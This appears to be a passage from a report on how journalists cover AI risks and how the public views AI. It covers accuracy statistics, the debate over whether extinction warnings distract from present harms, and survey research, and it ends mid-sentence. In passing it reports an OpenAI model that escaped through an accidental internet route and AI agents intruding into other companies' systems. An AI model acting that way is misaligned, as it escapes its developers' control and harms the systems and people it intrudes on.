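The journalists disagreed about how much they needed to know about AI, and some held conflicting views themselves. As generalists they relied on experts, and some thought a reporter did not have to understand AI in depth as long as the published article was accurate. But those who knew more recognised more risks, and raised ones their sources had not mentioned. For example, a reporter who has never heard of misalignment is unlikely to ask the hospital what its system learned to do.

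Eight people are too few to represent a profession, and Betts chose them because they had covered the most sensitive uses of AI. However, journalists elsewhere describe similar problems. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025) reports a survey of 90 journalists in 32 countries for the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports reporters. When asked what hindered in-depth reporting in their region, 53% chose a lack of training in holding AI's makers and users to account, and 51% chose a poor understanding of basic concepts. Two-thirds thought coverage lacked depth, although that figure includes the 29% who called it "somewhat in-depth". The respondents were volunteers, and half had never written about AI. The Pulitzer Center also trains journalists, so it may have an interest in finding that they need training.

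Few newsrooms have an AI specialist. *The Case for Journalism on AI* estimates that roughly 20 journalists in the world cover AI full-time and about 100 cover it part-time. The estimate comes from Tarbell, which promotes reporting on AI and so has an interest in showing that there is too little of it.

*Hype vs. Doom*, by Braun and Eckert, describes a meeting where German journalists who specialise in technology also complained of superficial coverage. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research had brought together reporters, section editors and editors-in-chief. They said that many newsrooms leave AI to the technology desk, even though it now affects every other desk's subjects. The depth of coverage then depends on individual journalists who have taught themselves about AI, mostly in their free time. In New Zealand, by contrast, AI stories went to whichever reporters happened to come across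 them. Under either arrangement, a story may go to someone who doesn't understand the technology.

Knowledge of a subject, however, may improve a reporter's explanations without making the reporter more likely to write them. Swain and Hobson cite earlier research in which specialist science reporters included no more explanation than general reporters did, and an experiment by Rowan in which students who knew more about a topic explained it better. The section of the newspaper mattered more. In the newspapers that Swain and Hobson studied, 72% of the stem-cell stories in health sections explained something, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in national or political news. If AI stories follow the same pattern, training reporters will achieve little unless their editors also want explanations.

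### Figures that reporters cannot check

The New Zealand journalists found academics helpful because they suggested angles, filled gaps in reporters' knowledge and sometimes pointed out a risk that nobody else had raised. Government agencies and companies were often less forthcoming. Journalists had to file official information requests to get data on the government's use of AI, and private companies had no duty to disclose anything. A company can leave out a risk, and a reporter may not know enough to notice.

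Most of the eight said they distrusted sources outside universities, but this did not always affect what they published. Betts went back to three of their articles and found a potentially misleading statistic in each. One journalist had reported a company's claim that its model was 92% accurate, and told Betts, "I had no reason not to believe them." Another had reported a test of a government model and learned later that the sample was very small. The third had used a measure of accuracy that sounded impressive but was not the one the industry normally uses.

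An accuracy figure like 92% can mean almost nothing by itself. If eight in every 100 benefit claims are fraudulent, a program that approves every claim is right 92% of the time but never catches a fraud. To explain the risk, a reporter would have to find out which mistakes a program makes, how often, and who suffers as a result, and the company may be the only one that knows.

Betts suggests that sceptical reporters may still have printed such numbers because they lacked time and resources, and notes that they had no independent data to compare them with. Specialists interviewed by Fermiano and Goerg described independent checks of developers' claims as nearly impossible. That is a fair description of a private system that sorts benefit claims or job applications, but it is too sweeping for a public chatbot, which any reporter can try. These conditions make it easy to repeat what companies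 say, and Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes from existing research that reporters often do.

Consulting independent experts does not always solve the problem, because they disagree. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists, who often preferred academics as sources. One of them, who worked for a national broadcaster, had attended a forum where some experts said AI was not yet a threat and others said safety rules were urgent. The journalist could not tell who was right, and said the newsroom might leave out some views because it could not verify them. For a reporter in that position, it is safer to mention "risks" without explaining them, since nobody can call that wrong.

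Politics also plays a part in China. Some of Kuai's interviewees said they stressed the benefits of AI because the technology served national goals. But one of them had also produced a report on fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), in which police and technology companies explained how to recognise the fakes. The harm was already happening, the experts could agree on the facts, and viewers could use the information.

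### One word for many technologies

The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Artificial Intelligence Everywhere Now?* describes a listener to a German media podcast who complained that reports on AI are often not the ones he remembers. He also asked whether reporters were putting too many topics under the heading of AI. The journalists at the German meeting saw the same problem, and said that reporters with limited expertise use "AI" as an umbrella term for very different technologies, which makes it hard to be precise.

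The term "AI" makes risks harder to explain because it covers technologies that fail in different ways. A program that reads X-rays may miss tumours in patients unlike those in its training data. A chatbot may invent a court case. A system that runs a waiting list may shorten the list in a way nobody wanted. A reporter who writes that "AI can make mistakes" is correct about all three but has no single mechanism to describe.

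Readers then supply the missing explanation themselves. Nieman Lab's *“AI” discourse as misinformation* argues that many imagine artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do most things people can, when the story is about a chatbot. It also argues that vague language lets companies define the term to suit themselves. Kuai's interviewees often made the opposite mistake and equated AI with chatbots and image generators. This can lead people to overlook the systems that banks and governments use to make decisions about them.

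Svea Eckert, the technology journalist who led the German meeting, called the conversation about AI "often very abstract" in *Covering AI* (2026), an interview for the European Science-Media Hub (ESMH). She was interviewing journalists across German newsrooms at the time, and found that the speed of the news left them too little time to understand the technology. She thinks reporters should ask which systems they are writing about, who uses them and who is accountable.

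### News that waits for events

News about AI usually starts with an event. The German journalists said that newsrooms take up the subject when something new, unexpected or troubling happens, such as a public failure or a government office's decision to use AI. Kuai's interviewees mentioned summits, product launches, cases of misuse and new regulations. The event gives the reporter a topic, a deadline and often sources. If ministers at a summit speak of "AI risks", a reporter can quote them accurately without explaining what the risks are.

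Risks that build up slowly, as when a doctor gradually stops questioning a program's advice, give reporters no single event to cover. In the six-country study, the category for overreliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency received the least coverage, at 9.3% of articles on harm. That fits the idea that news favours sudden events, although the researchers did not test why the figure was so low.

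The German journalists partly blamed the algorithms that distribute stories online, which they thought do more than traditional news judgement to spread dramatic visions of the future. They also compared AI with climate change, another subject on which reporters assume the audience knows the basics when many people do not. People who have never tried AI may read the same article as people who use it at work every day, and they won't follow it if the reporter writes for the daily users.

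### How much brevity excuses

Betts does not see brief reporting or reliance on experts as a flaw in itself, because journalism works that way. A reporter with 500 words on the hospital's new system cannot explain bias, privacy, cyberattacks and misalignment and still have room for the news. A sensible rule is to explain only the risk that matters most to the story. The 42.6% figure counts a passing mention the same as an article's main subject, so it overstates the problem if most of those references were asides.

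Lack of space is a weaker excuse than it seems, though. The full explanation of the hospital's waiting list takes fewer than 80 words, and Swain and Hobson found no clear tendency for longer stories to explain more. Deadlines did not fully account for missing explanations either. Broadcasters' websites publish throughout the day, yet 57% of their stories explained something, compared with 28% in newspapers. Earlier research that Swain and Hobson cite did find that reporters explained more when they had more time, but the two thought it mattered more whether a publication saw explaining as part of its purpose.

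Garance Burke, a journalist at the Associated Press, told the Reuters Institute that reporters should not assume AI is too difficult for them. She recommended asking ordinary questions, such as where a system is used, how well it performs, who profits and which communities it may harm. A reporter with no technical training could get most of the waiting-list explanation by asking these questions. They are less useful when only the company can answer them. The journalist who printed the 92% figure knew how well the system was supposed to perform, but had no independent data to check the figure against.

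Some risks are harder to explain because there are no past cases to report on. A reporter can show how fraud works by interviewing a victim and a detective, but has to explain an AI takeover using laboratory tests and scenarios that experts dispute. Readers may mistake one vivid scenario for a forecast, so a detailed report can be more misleading than a vague one.

Reporters can explain the early steps even though there is no precedent. OpenAI's escaped model, for example, gave them a real case of a system doing something its makers had not intended. They could describe what the model did, how the company found out and what damage followed, then explain where the evidence stops and what further steps a more capable system would have to take before people lost control of it for good.

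## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Some critics object to reporters spending their limited time on how people might lose control of AI. They argue that talk of extinction distracts the public, newsrooms and governments from harm that AI products already cause. They may be right about one of these groups and wrong about another, because stories about extinction could fill the front pages without changing what readers worry about or what legislators vote on.

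### The case for distraction

News programmes and parliaments have limited time, so time spent on one danger is lost to another. Dramatic dangers have an advantage. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, as saying that the warnings of September 2026 "have gained huge coverage because these kinds of things always do". If legislators then prepare for superintelligence, they have less time for today's chatbots, and a law that applies only to machines nobody has built costs companies nothing for now. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert whom Ball cites, thinks claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

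Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were already complaining in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms. In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks are not constructive. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case that year in Scientific American, and added that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding.

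A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It did not rule out catastrophic risks, however. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that speculation about existential threats should not obscure documented harms.

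Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, makes the most forceful recent case that warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms. He describes a "playbook" that technology companies use to talk about risk while blocking action on it. He says their leaders issue vague statements about existential risk every few years, which divert journalists and politicians from facial recognition, targeted advertising and abuse of copyright. He adds that many of these leaders lobby in private against the regulation they call for in public. By his count, around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington, and the industry's federal lobbying budget was over $40 million for the first half of 2026. These figures show that companies resist regulation, but companies could do that without talking about extinction.

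Companies can also use the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, who said as Meta's president of global affairs that current problems with AI deserved full attention. A company that builds powerful models may gain as much when regulators ignore future dangers as when they ignore present ones.

Swoboda and colleagues also break the argument into steps. Its supporters claim that talk of extinction raises investment in AI, lets executives dominate the policy debate, shifts that debate to future systems and leads politicians to legislate for them. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion,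 but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. They also doubt that attention to one AI risk has to come at the expense of another. Their paper is not neutral, since Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction draw individual readers' attention from present harms. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

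The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines about existential risks, each with a few opening lines. The second read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read five about the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

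In the first experiment, participants then rated the extent to which AI could cause various outcomes. The researchers realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The table shows how headlines about extinction changed the ratings. The last column gives an adjusted P-value, which indicates how easily chance could produce such a result. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. It is adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few are likely to seem correct by chance.

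| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
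| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the evidence for this was weaker on the ten-point scale. Their ratings of present harms did not consistently fall, and the rating for one harm clearly rose in the first experiment. The only result that supports the distraction argument is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. However, half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

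In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally. Perhaps some had a milder catastrophe in mind, or rated anything that sounded serious highly.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, praised the paper and wrote that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. He thought the argument had been wrong about policy too. People working on extinction risk and people working on present harms had, he thought, often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

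### Concern and attention

The experiments are good evidence about people's concern for present harms, but the distraction argument is about attention. A woman who has read about extinction may still rate biased hiring software as a serious problem, but talk mostly about extinction and write to her senator only about that. Her ratings would not show that her attention had shifted. The researchers also asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings.

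Real news also differs from the experiment because one story can replace another. A newspaper may run a story about extinction instead of one about bias, and its readers then miss what the second story would have told them. The experiment compared participants who read about extinction with a control group that read nothing, so reading about extinction did not take the place of reading anything else.

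Five headlines are little exposure compared with the coverage that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Repeated warnings might have a stronger effect, or people might get used to them. Trippenbach and colleagues write that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, which suggests the subject does not hold the public's attention for long.

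Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. That is a fair reading of the experiments, which make it unlikely that reading about extinction stops people minding about bias or lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of individual distraction but still calls the wider question contested. Other evidence is needed to judge whether warnings of extinction draw news coverage, funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

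### What newsrooms leave out

Editors could neglect present harms even while their readers care about them. Coverage up to October 2024 gives little sign of this, since Allaham and colleagues found far more articles on harms to society than on existential risks. Vague warnings and reports of particular dangers rose together after ChatGPT's launch, so there seems to have been room for both while coverage was growing. Neither finding shows what happened in September 2026. To find out, researchers would have to count stories about present harms before and after Coxon's resignation, and allow for the overall growth of AI news.

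Talk of extinction can also lead reporters to leave important facts out of a story. Ball gives the example of OpenAI's escaped model, which many reporters described as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. A reporter who concentrates on the rogue machine may never ask who left that route open. A regulator could deal with that failing now, and it matters as much to people who fear that a future model will escape for good as to those concerned with present harms.

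Jones complains that journalists repeated estimates such as a 10% chance of extinction and seldom asked for evidence. Marcus goes further, arguing that constant attention to the end of the world has made existing harms worse. Poor questioning is easy to demonstrate from the interviews, but Marcus's claim is much harder to establish because someone would have to show that a remedy for fraud or bias failed for lack of coverage.

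### Searches, grants and research papers

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on observations from 2023, when existential risk first became general news. Google searches related to AI ethics and present harms grew or held steady, and foundations kept funding organisations that work on them. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

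This evidence is weak. ChatGPT increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so searches about bias could have risen, but more slowly than searches about extinction. A foundation may take months to approve a grant, so one awarded in August could reflect priorities from before the spring. Still, the figures make a sudden collapse in support unlikely.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for words linked to different harms. The number of papers on AI safety rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. The main topics remained present harms: unreliable information, discrimination and hate speech. But among 18,000 papers in 2025, they found only 10 on threats to cognitive and mental health and none on the loss of skills through reliance on AI.

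Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, including companies' need to comply with existing laws, their commercial incentives and the difficulty of identifying such harms early. Talk of extinction is not one of the five, but they admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. They also did not count papers on loss of control, so their figures cannot show whether that subject grew at the expense of others.

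### What lawmakers do with their time

A narrow definition of "safety" could also mislead governments. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a hypothetical research community that uses the word to mean only the prevention of catastrophic harm from future systems. Politicians would then consult experts on that subject alone, and developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

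At Britain's 2023 AI summit, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Mulgan complains that the AI Safety Institute launched there, which tests models, addresses only a tiny fraction of the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global threats, much as climate summits give priority to warming over local air pollution. That may justify the agenda, but ministers still spent most of those discussions on subjects other than present harms.

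American states have mostly legislated on present harms rather than catastrophic risk. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, particularly to protect children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists common requirements, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine and having a procedure for users in crisis. Legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, far more than in any other category of AI legislation, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

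The number of state AI bills also grew fast enough for several subjects to gain at once. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 state bills on AI in 2023 and 1,200 in 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026 more than half the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws that term. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes a move towards separate bills for distinct harms in areas such as health care and employment.

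A count of laws does not distinguish strict laws from weak ones. Chatbots that endanger children are also the present harm most likely to make the news, so these laws are little evidence of whether legislators are paying attention to the facial recognition and copyright abuses on Mulgan's list. Even so, legislators would be unlikely to have passed this many laws if they had lost interest in present harms.

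In Washington, opposition to state AI laws is a more direct obstacle to addressing present harms than fear of extinction is. The Trump administration and some federal lawmakers have tried to stop or limit new state laws on AI, whichever harms those laws address. Warnings of extinction may have helped the case for regulation. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Coxon's resignation set off new demands for regulation in Washington. Futrelle connects the extinction warning with intrusions that AI agents had already made into other companies' systems that summer, and wants aggressive regulation in response to both.

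Some remedies do compete for money and time. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic material from a model's training data. Legislators worried about discrimination might put that first, while those worried about extinction might consider it useless and want to fund something else instead.

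## How public views differ from experts' and what shapes them

Reporters and legislators who want to understand AI usually ask specialists, who expect far more good from it than the public does. One explanation for this gap is that the public worries because it lacks information, which scholars of science communication call the deficit view. If so, better reporting should calm people. But people may also worry because they expect AI to make them worse off or because they distrust those who build it, and then a clearer account of the technology could leave them just as worried, or more so.

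### How far apart the two groups are

The most detailed comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults with a survey of about 1,000 experts. The experts were authors or speakers at AI conferences who lived in the United States and whose work or research involved AI.

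| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned that AI will lead to job losses | 25% | 56% |
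| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% |

Both the public and experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives and feared that regulation would fall short. Neither group had much confidence in government or companies to regulate AI well, so experts can evidently expect great things of the technology without trusting the people running it. Both groups were also sceptical about AI's role in news and elections.

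The Pew Research Center adjusts its survey of the public to match the population, but it could not adjust the experts' answers to match their profession because nobody has a full list of AI experts. The results therefore depend on who replied, especially on the mix of men and women. Among the experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. The women's views were closer to the general public's than to those of the male experts. Since these men and women work in the same field, ignorance of AI probably doesn't explain the gap between them.

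*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out for Anthropic, instead compared the public with the company's own staff. In August 2026 the researchers asked 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. Any employee counted as an insider, so the staff responses don't represent experts in general.

The employees and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, but not on what it would be able to do next. Among employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, employees thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while other workers said 28%. Employees also reported saving more time with AI now. Among people who used it at work, 59% of employees said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the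 public.

### Knowledge, values and who gains

These figures suggest that experience explains part of the gap. A programmer who finishes a day's work before lunch with AI has a reason to expect rapid change that a care worker lacks. Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the growth each person's answers implied for the American economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time saved accounted for more of the difference than any other factor.

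However, greater experience did not make the staff relaxed about jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong in each. If the public came to share the staff's view of what AI will be able to do, it might well become more worried about unemployment. Pew's experts were much less concerned about job losses than the public was, but they answered two years earlier and few of them can have worked at a company like Anthropic, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

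Values also shape public views of AI. When Pew asked people who saw high risks in AI to describe the main one in their own words, the most common answer, from 27%, was that it would erode human abilities and social connections. In a September 2025 podcast interview about the surveys with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, Rob Wiblin said he shared that concern but would not put it first, and doubted that many people in the industry would. In the same surveys, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% said the same of judging whether two people could fall in love. Making AI more accurate would not satisfy someone who thinks it should have no role in such matters.

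Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Both groups could be right, because investment in AI makes a machine-learning researcher's skills more valuable and may make a translator's less valuable. Self-interest doesn't explain their disagreement about the national economy as simply, since both groups were judging the same economy. Experts may be generalising from their own gains, or they may know something about productivity that the public does not.

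### What reading the news does

Surveys disagree on whether following the news goes with a more positive or a more negative view of AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Among those who paid attention to news, particularly about the political and ethical side of new technologies, 60.3% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 52% of all respondents. But in the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker at USC* (2025), people who got a lot of their news online saw a greater risk of disinformation.

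Eom and colleagues write that attention to the media "increased" support, but they surveyed people only once, so they cannot know that it did. Suppose a survey finds that heavy readers of AI news rate their fear of AI at 7 out of 10, and light readers rate theirs at 5. The articles may have frightened the heavy readers, or people who were already afraid may have looked for more articles. A third factor may also explain both. For example, a translator whose trade is shrinking may read more about AI and fear it more because of her job.

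Researchers can narrow this down with a panel study, which questions the same people several times. If the heavy readers were already at 7 and the light readers at 5 before a wave of coverage, that wave did not cause the gap. If both groups started at 5 and only the heavy readers rose to 7, the coverage is a much more likely cause. A panel also shows whether people who were afraid at the start read more afterwards, which would suggest that fear led to the reading.

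Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, applied this approach to Dutch news about ChatGPT. A moral panic is a wave of public alarm, fed by the media, that is out of proportion to the threat. To find out whether ChatGPT had set one off, they examined the views in the news and those of its audience, and linked what people had read about the chatbot to changes in their opinions over time. Measuring only the time people spend with the news would be too crude, because coverage varies. One newspaper may warn for weeks about cheating in schools while another prints tips for office workers, and there is no reason to expect their readers' opinions to change in the same way.

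Even a panel study can't rule out that some outside event changed both what people read and how much they worry. If a translator loses her biggest client between two rounds of questions, she may read more about AI and worry more, and the reading will appear to have caused the worry. Only an experiment solves this problem, because it assigns what people read at random. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about extinction showed that news can shift opinion. But researchers chose the headlines and collected participants' ratings straight afterwards, whereas a panel follows what people choose to read over a longer period. The two methods complement each other, but neither explains much about why one person opens an article that another ignores.

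### Whether using AI makes people like it

The more often people use AI, the better their opinion of it tends to be. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on 10,890 online interviews with Americans between April and August 2025, found that 72% of those who used AI every day in their personal lives called it a good thing. That fell to 57% of weekly users, 49% of monthly users and 22% of people who did not use it at all. Daily users made up only 6% of adults and non-users 51%, which helps to explain why opinion as a whole leaned negative.

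Civiqs, a polling company, acknowledges that it cannot tell whether using AI leads people to approve of it, approval leads them to use it, or something else leads to both. Social position could be that other factor, since the Shorenstein Center at Harvard found that younger, richer and better-educated Americans are driving the adoption of AI.

Recent polling gives some reason to doubt that familiarity with AI breeds approval. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, repeated several questions from April 2025. Between the two polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Use may still have improved the opinions of those who took it up, but if so, other events lowered public opinion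 by more.

Age doesn't show a consistent pattern either. In Civiqs' data, Americans under 35 were the most likely to have tried a chatbot, yet 54% of them did not trust AI to be helpful, slightly more than among pensioners. Eom and colleagues found that 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI highly risky for society, against 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. By contrast, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that across 25 countries, older people and those who go online less were especially likely to be more concerned than excited.

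Using AI at work may give people something new to worry about. Pew found that 42% of workers who used AI expected it to lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, compared with 30% of those who did not use it. People can like the tool and still fear for their profession. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a set of interviews with Claude users, describes many people who felt hope and alarm at once. One lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts and wondered, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Because everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude, the interviews don't show how the half of the population that stays away from AI feels.

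### Income, trust and the Seismic groups

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media and data to raise public awareness of AI, has made the fullest attempt to connect people's views of AI with the rest of their lives. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation reports that AI made about a third of respondents hopeful about the future and about a third fearful, with the rest in between. People with lower incomes and women were substantially more concerned than average, and the foundation puts women's concern at 2.2 times men's. Quinnipiac found a smaller gap in the United States, where 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned.

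To explain this, Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation, note that richer people tend to trust institutions because the system appears to work for them, while poorer people are more likely to feel aggrieved. They suggest that people see AI as part of that system. Many respondents described technological change as something that happens to them, and 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. On this account, a warehouse worker's view of AI depends less on AI than on rent, insecure shifts and a low opinion of the people at the top.

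The explanation is plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues inferred it by comparing their own results with another organisation's survey of trust, which does not show that distrust comes first. The effect of income is also hard to separate from that of using AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 60% of people in households earning under $50,000 a year expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 41% in households above $200,000. But among people with jobs, 62% of the richest group used AI for work, compared with 11% of the poorest. The rich might think better of AI because they are secure, because they use it, or because their employers pay for better versions. In education, however, 62% of both the richest and the poorest groups expected AI to do more harm than good.

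The income pattern also reverses between countries. The Economics Observatory, a British research website, used an Ipsos poll to show that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic about AI than poorer ones. Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank, worked with Seismic on a follow-up survey in Sweden, which is rich and has unusually high social trust. Swedes were more negative about AI's effects than people in the original five countries, especially on disinformation and unemployment. This suggests that trust in institutions is not enough to make a nation optimistic about AI.

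The foundation also sorted its respondents into groups. It asked them to place themselves on a scale between the two statements in each of 15 opposed pairs. Analysts then used a statistical method to merge answers that tended to go together, so that five questions about civic life, for example, would not count five times. Next, they used a second program to find clusters of people with similar answers and place each person in the cluster they most probably belonged to. They settled on 20 clusters, the number that best balanced close fit against complexity.

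From those 20 they picked out five groups that combined concern about AI, or a job exposed to it, with a readiness to take civic action. The foundation named them Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. Trippenbach and colleagues describe two in detail, and call the second World Guardians:

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
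|---|---|---|
| Estimated size across the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Who they are | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
| Relation to AI | Keen users who might trust it with their finances | Tend to mistrust its developers |
| Main worry | Their own jobs and financial stability | Future generations and society as a whole |
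| News habits | Follow the news closely, prefer international sources | Follow the news closely, prefer national and local television |

Simple explanations such as poverty or unfamiliarity with AI do not easily account for either group's worry. The Urbanites use AI eagerly but are very worried about it. The Guardians are well off and do not think their own jobs are especially vulnerable, yet they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

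The groups are less useful for describing the public as a whole. Analysts selected them because they were worried and active, so they cannot show how common such people are compared with the calm or the indifferent. Clustering programs will also divide almost any crowd into groups, and a different set of 15 questions would have produced different ones. The foundation, which wants people to mobilise over AI, called public opinion in its five groups "tinder-dry". This is a campaigner's prediction, and the survey cannot show whether any of the groups went on to mobilise because it only recorded what people thought in one month.

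### Films and conversation

Many people had a picture of dangerous AI long before they tried a chatbot. When Pew asked Americans to describe AI's risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Yam said she couldn't remember a feature film about a sinister smartphone. When Civiqs asked a similar question, 8% of those who gave a concern mainly feared that AI would become autonomous, often mentioning *The Terminator*, while 21% worried mainly about false or misleading output.

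These answers show that people use films to describe their fears about AI, but the films may not have caused those fears. Someone frightened by the news may simply cite the best-known example. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the television series *Black Mirror* influences how people discuss technology. They also point out that fiction can reduce concern, because an audience that associates an AI takeover with killer robots and heroes may dismiss it as entertainment. An experiment could test both ideas by showing some people such a film and others something else, then comparing their views.

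Conversation may shape public views of AI as much as the news does. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on studies of American elections from the 1940s and 1950s, in which voters were influenced mainly by well-informed people they knew and less by the media directly. Later researchers found the same in other countries, and online influencers may now play a similar role. None of these studies was about AI, but if the pattern holds, the effect of news is harder to measure. Someone who never reads about AI may hear about it from a relative who does, and a survey would record that person as unreached by the coverage.

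### Whether more information would calm people

The best evidence for the deficit view is that people who know little about AI are the least enthusiastic about it. Quinnipiac asked its respondents how much they felt they knew and compared their other answers:

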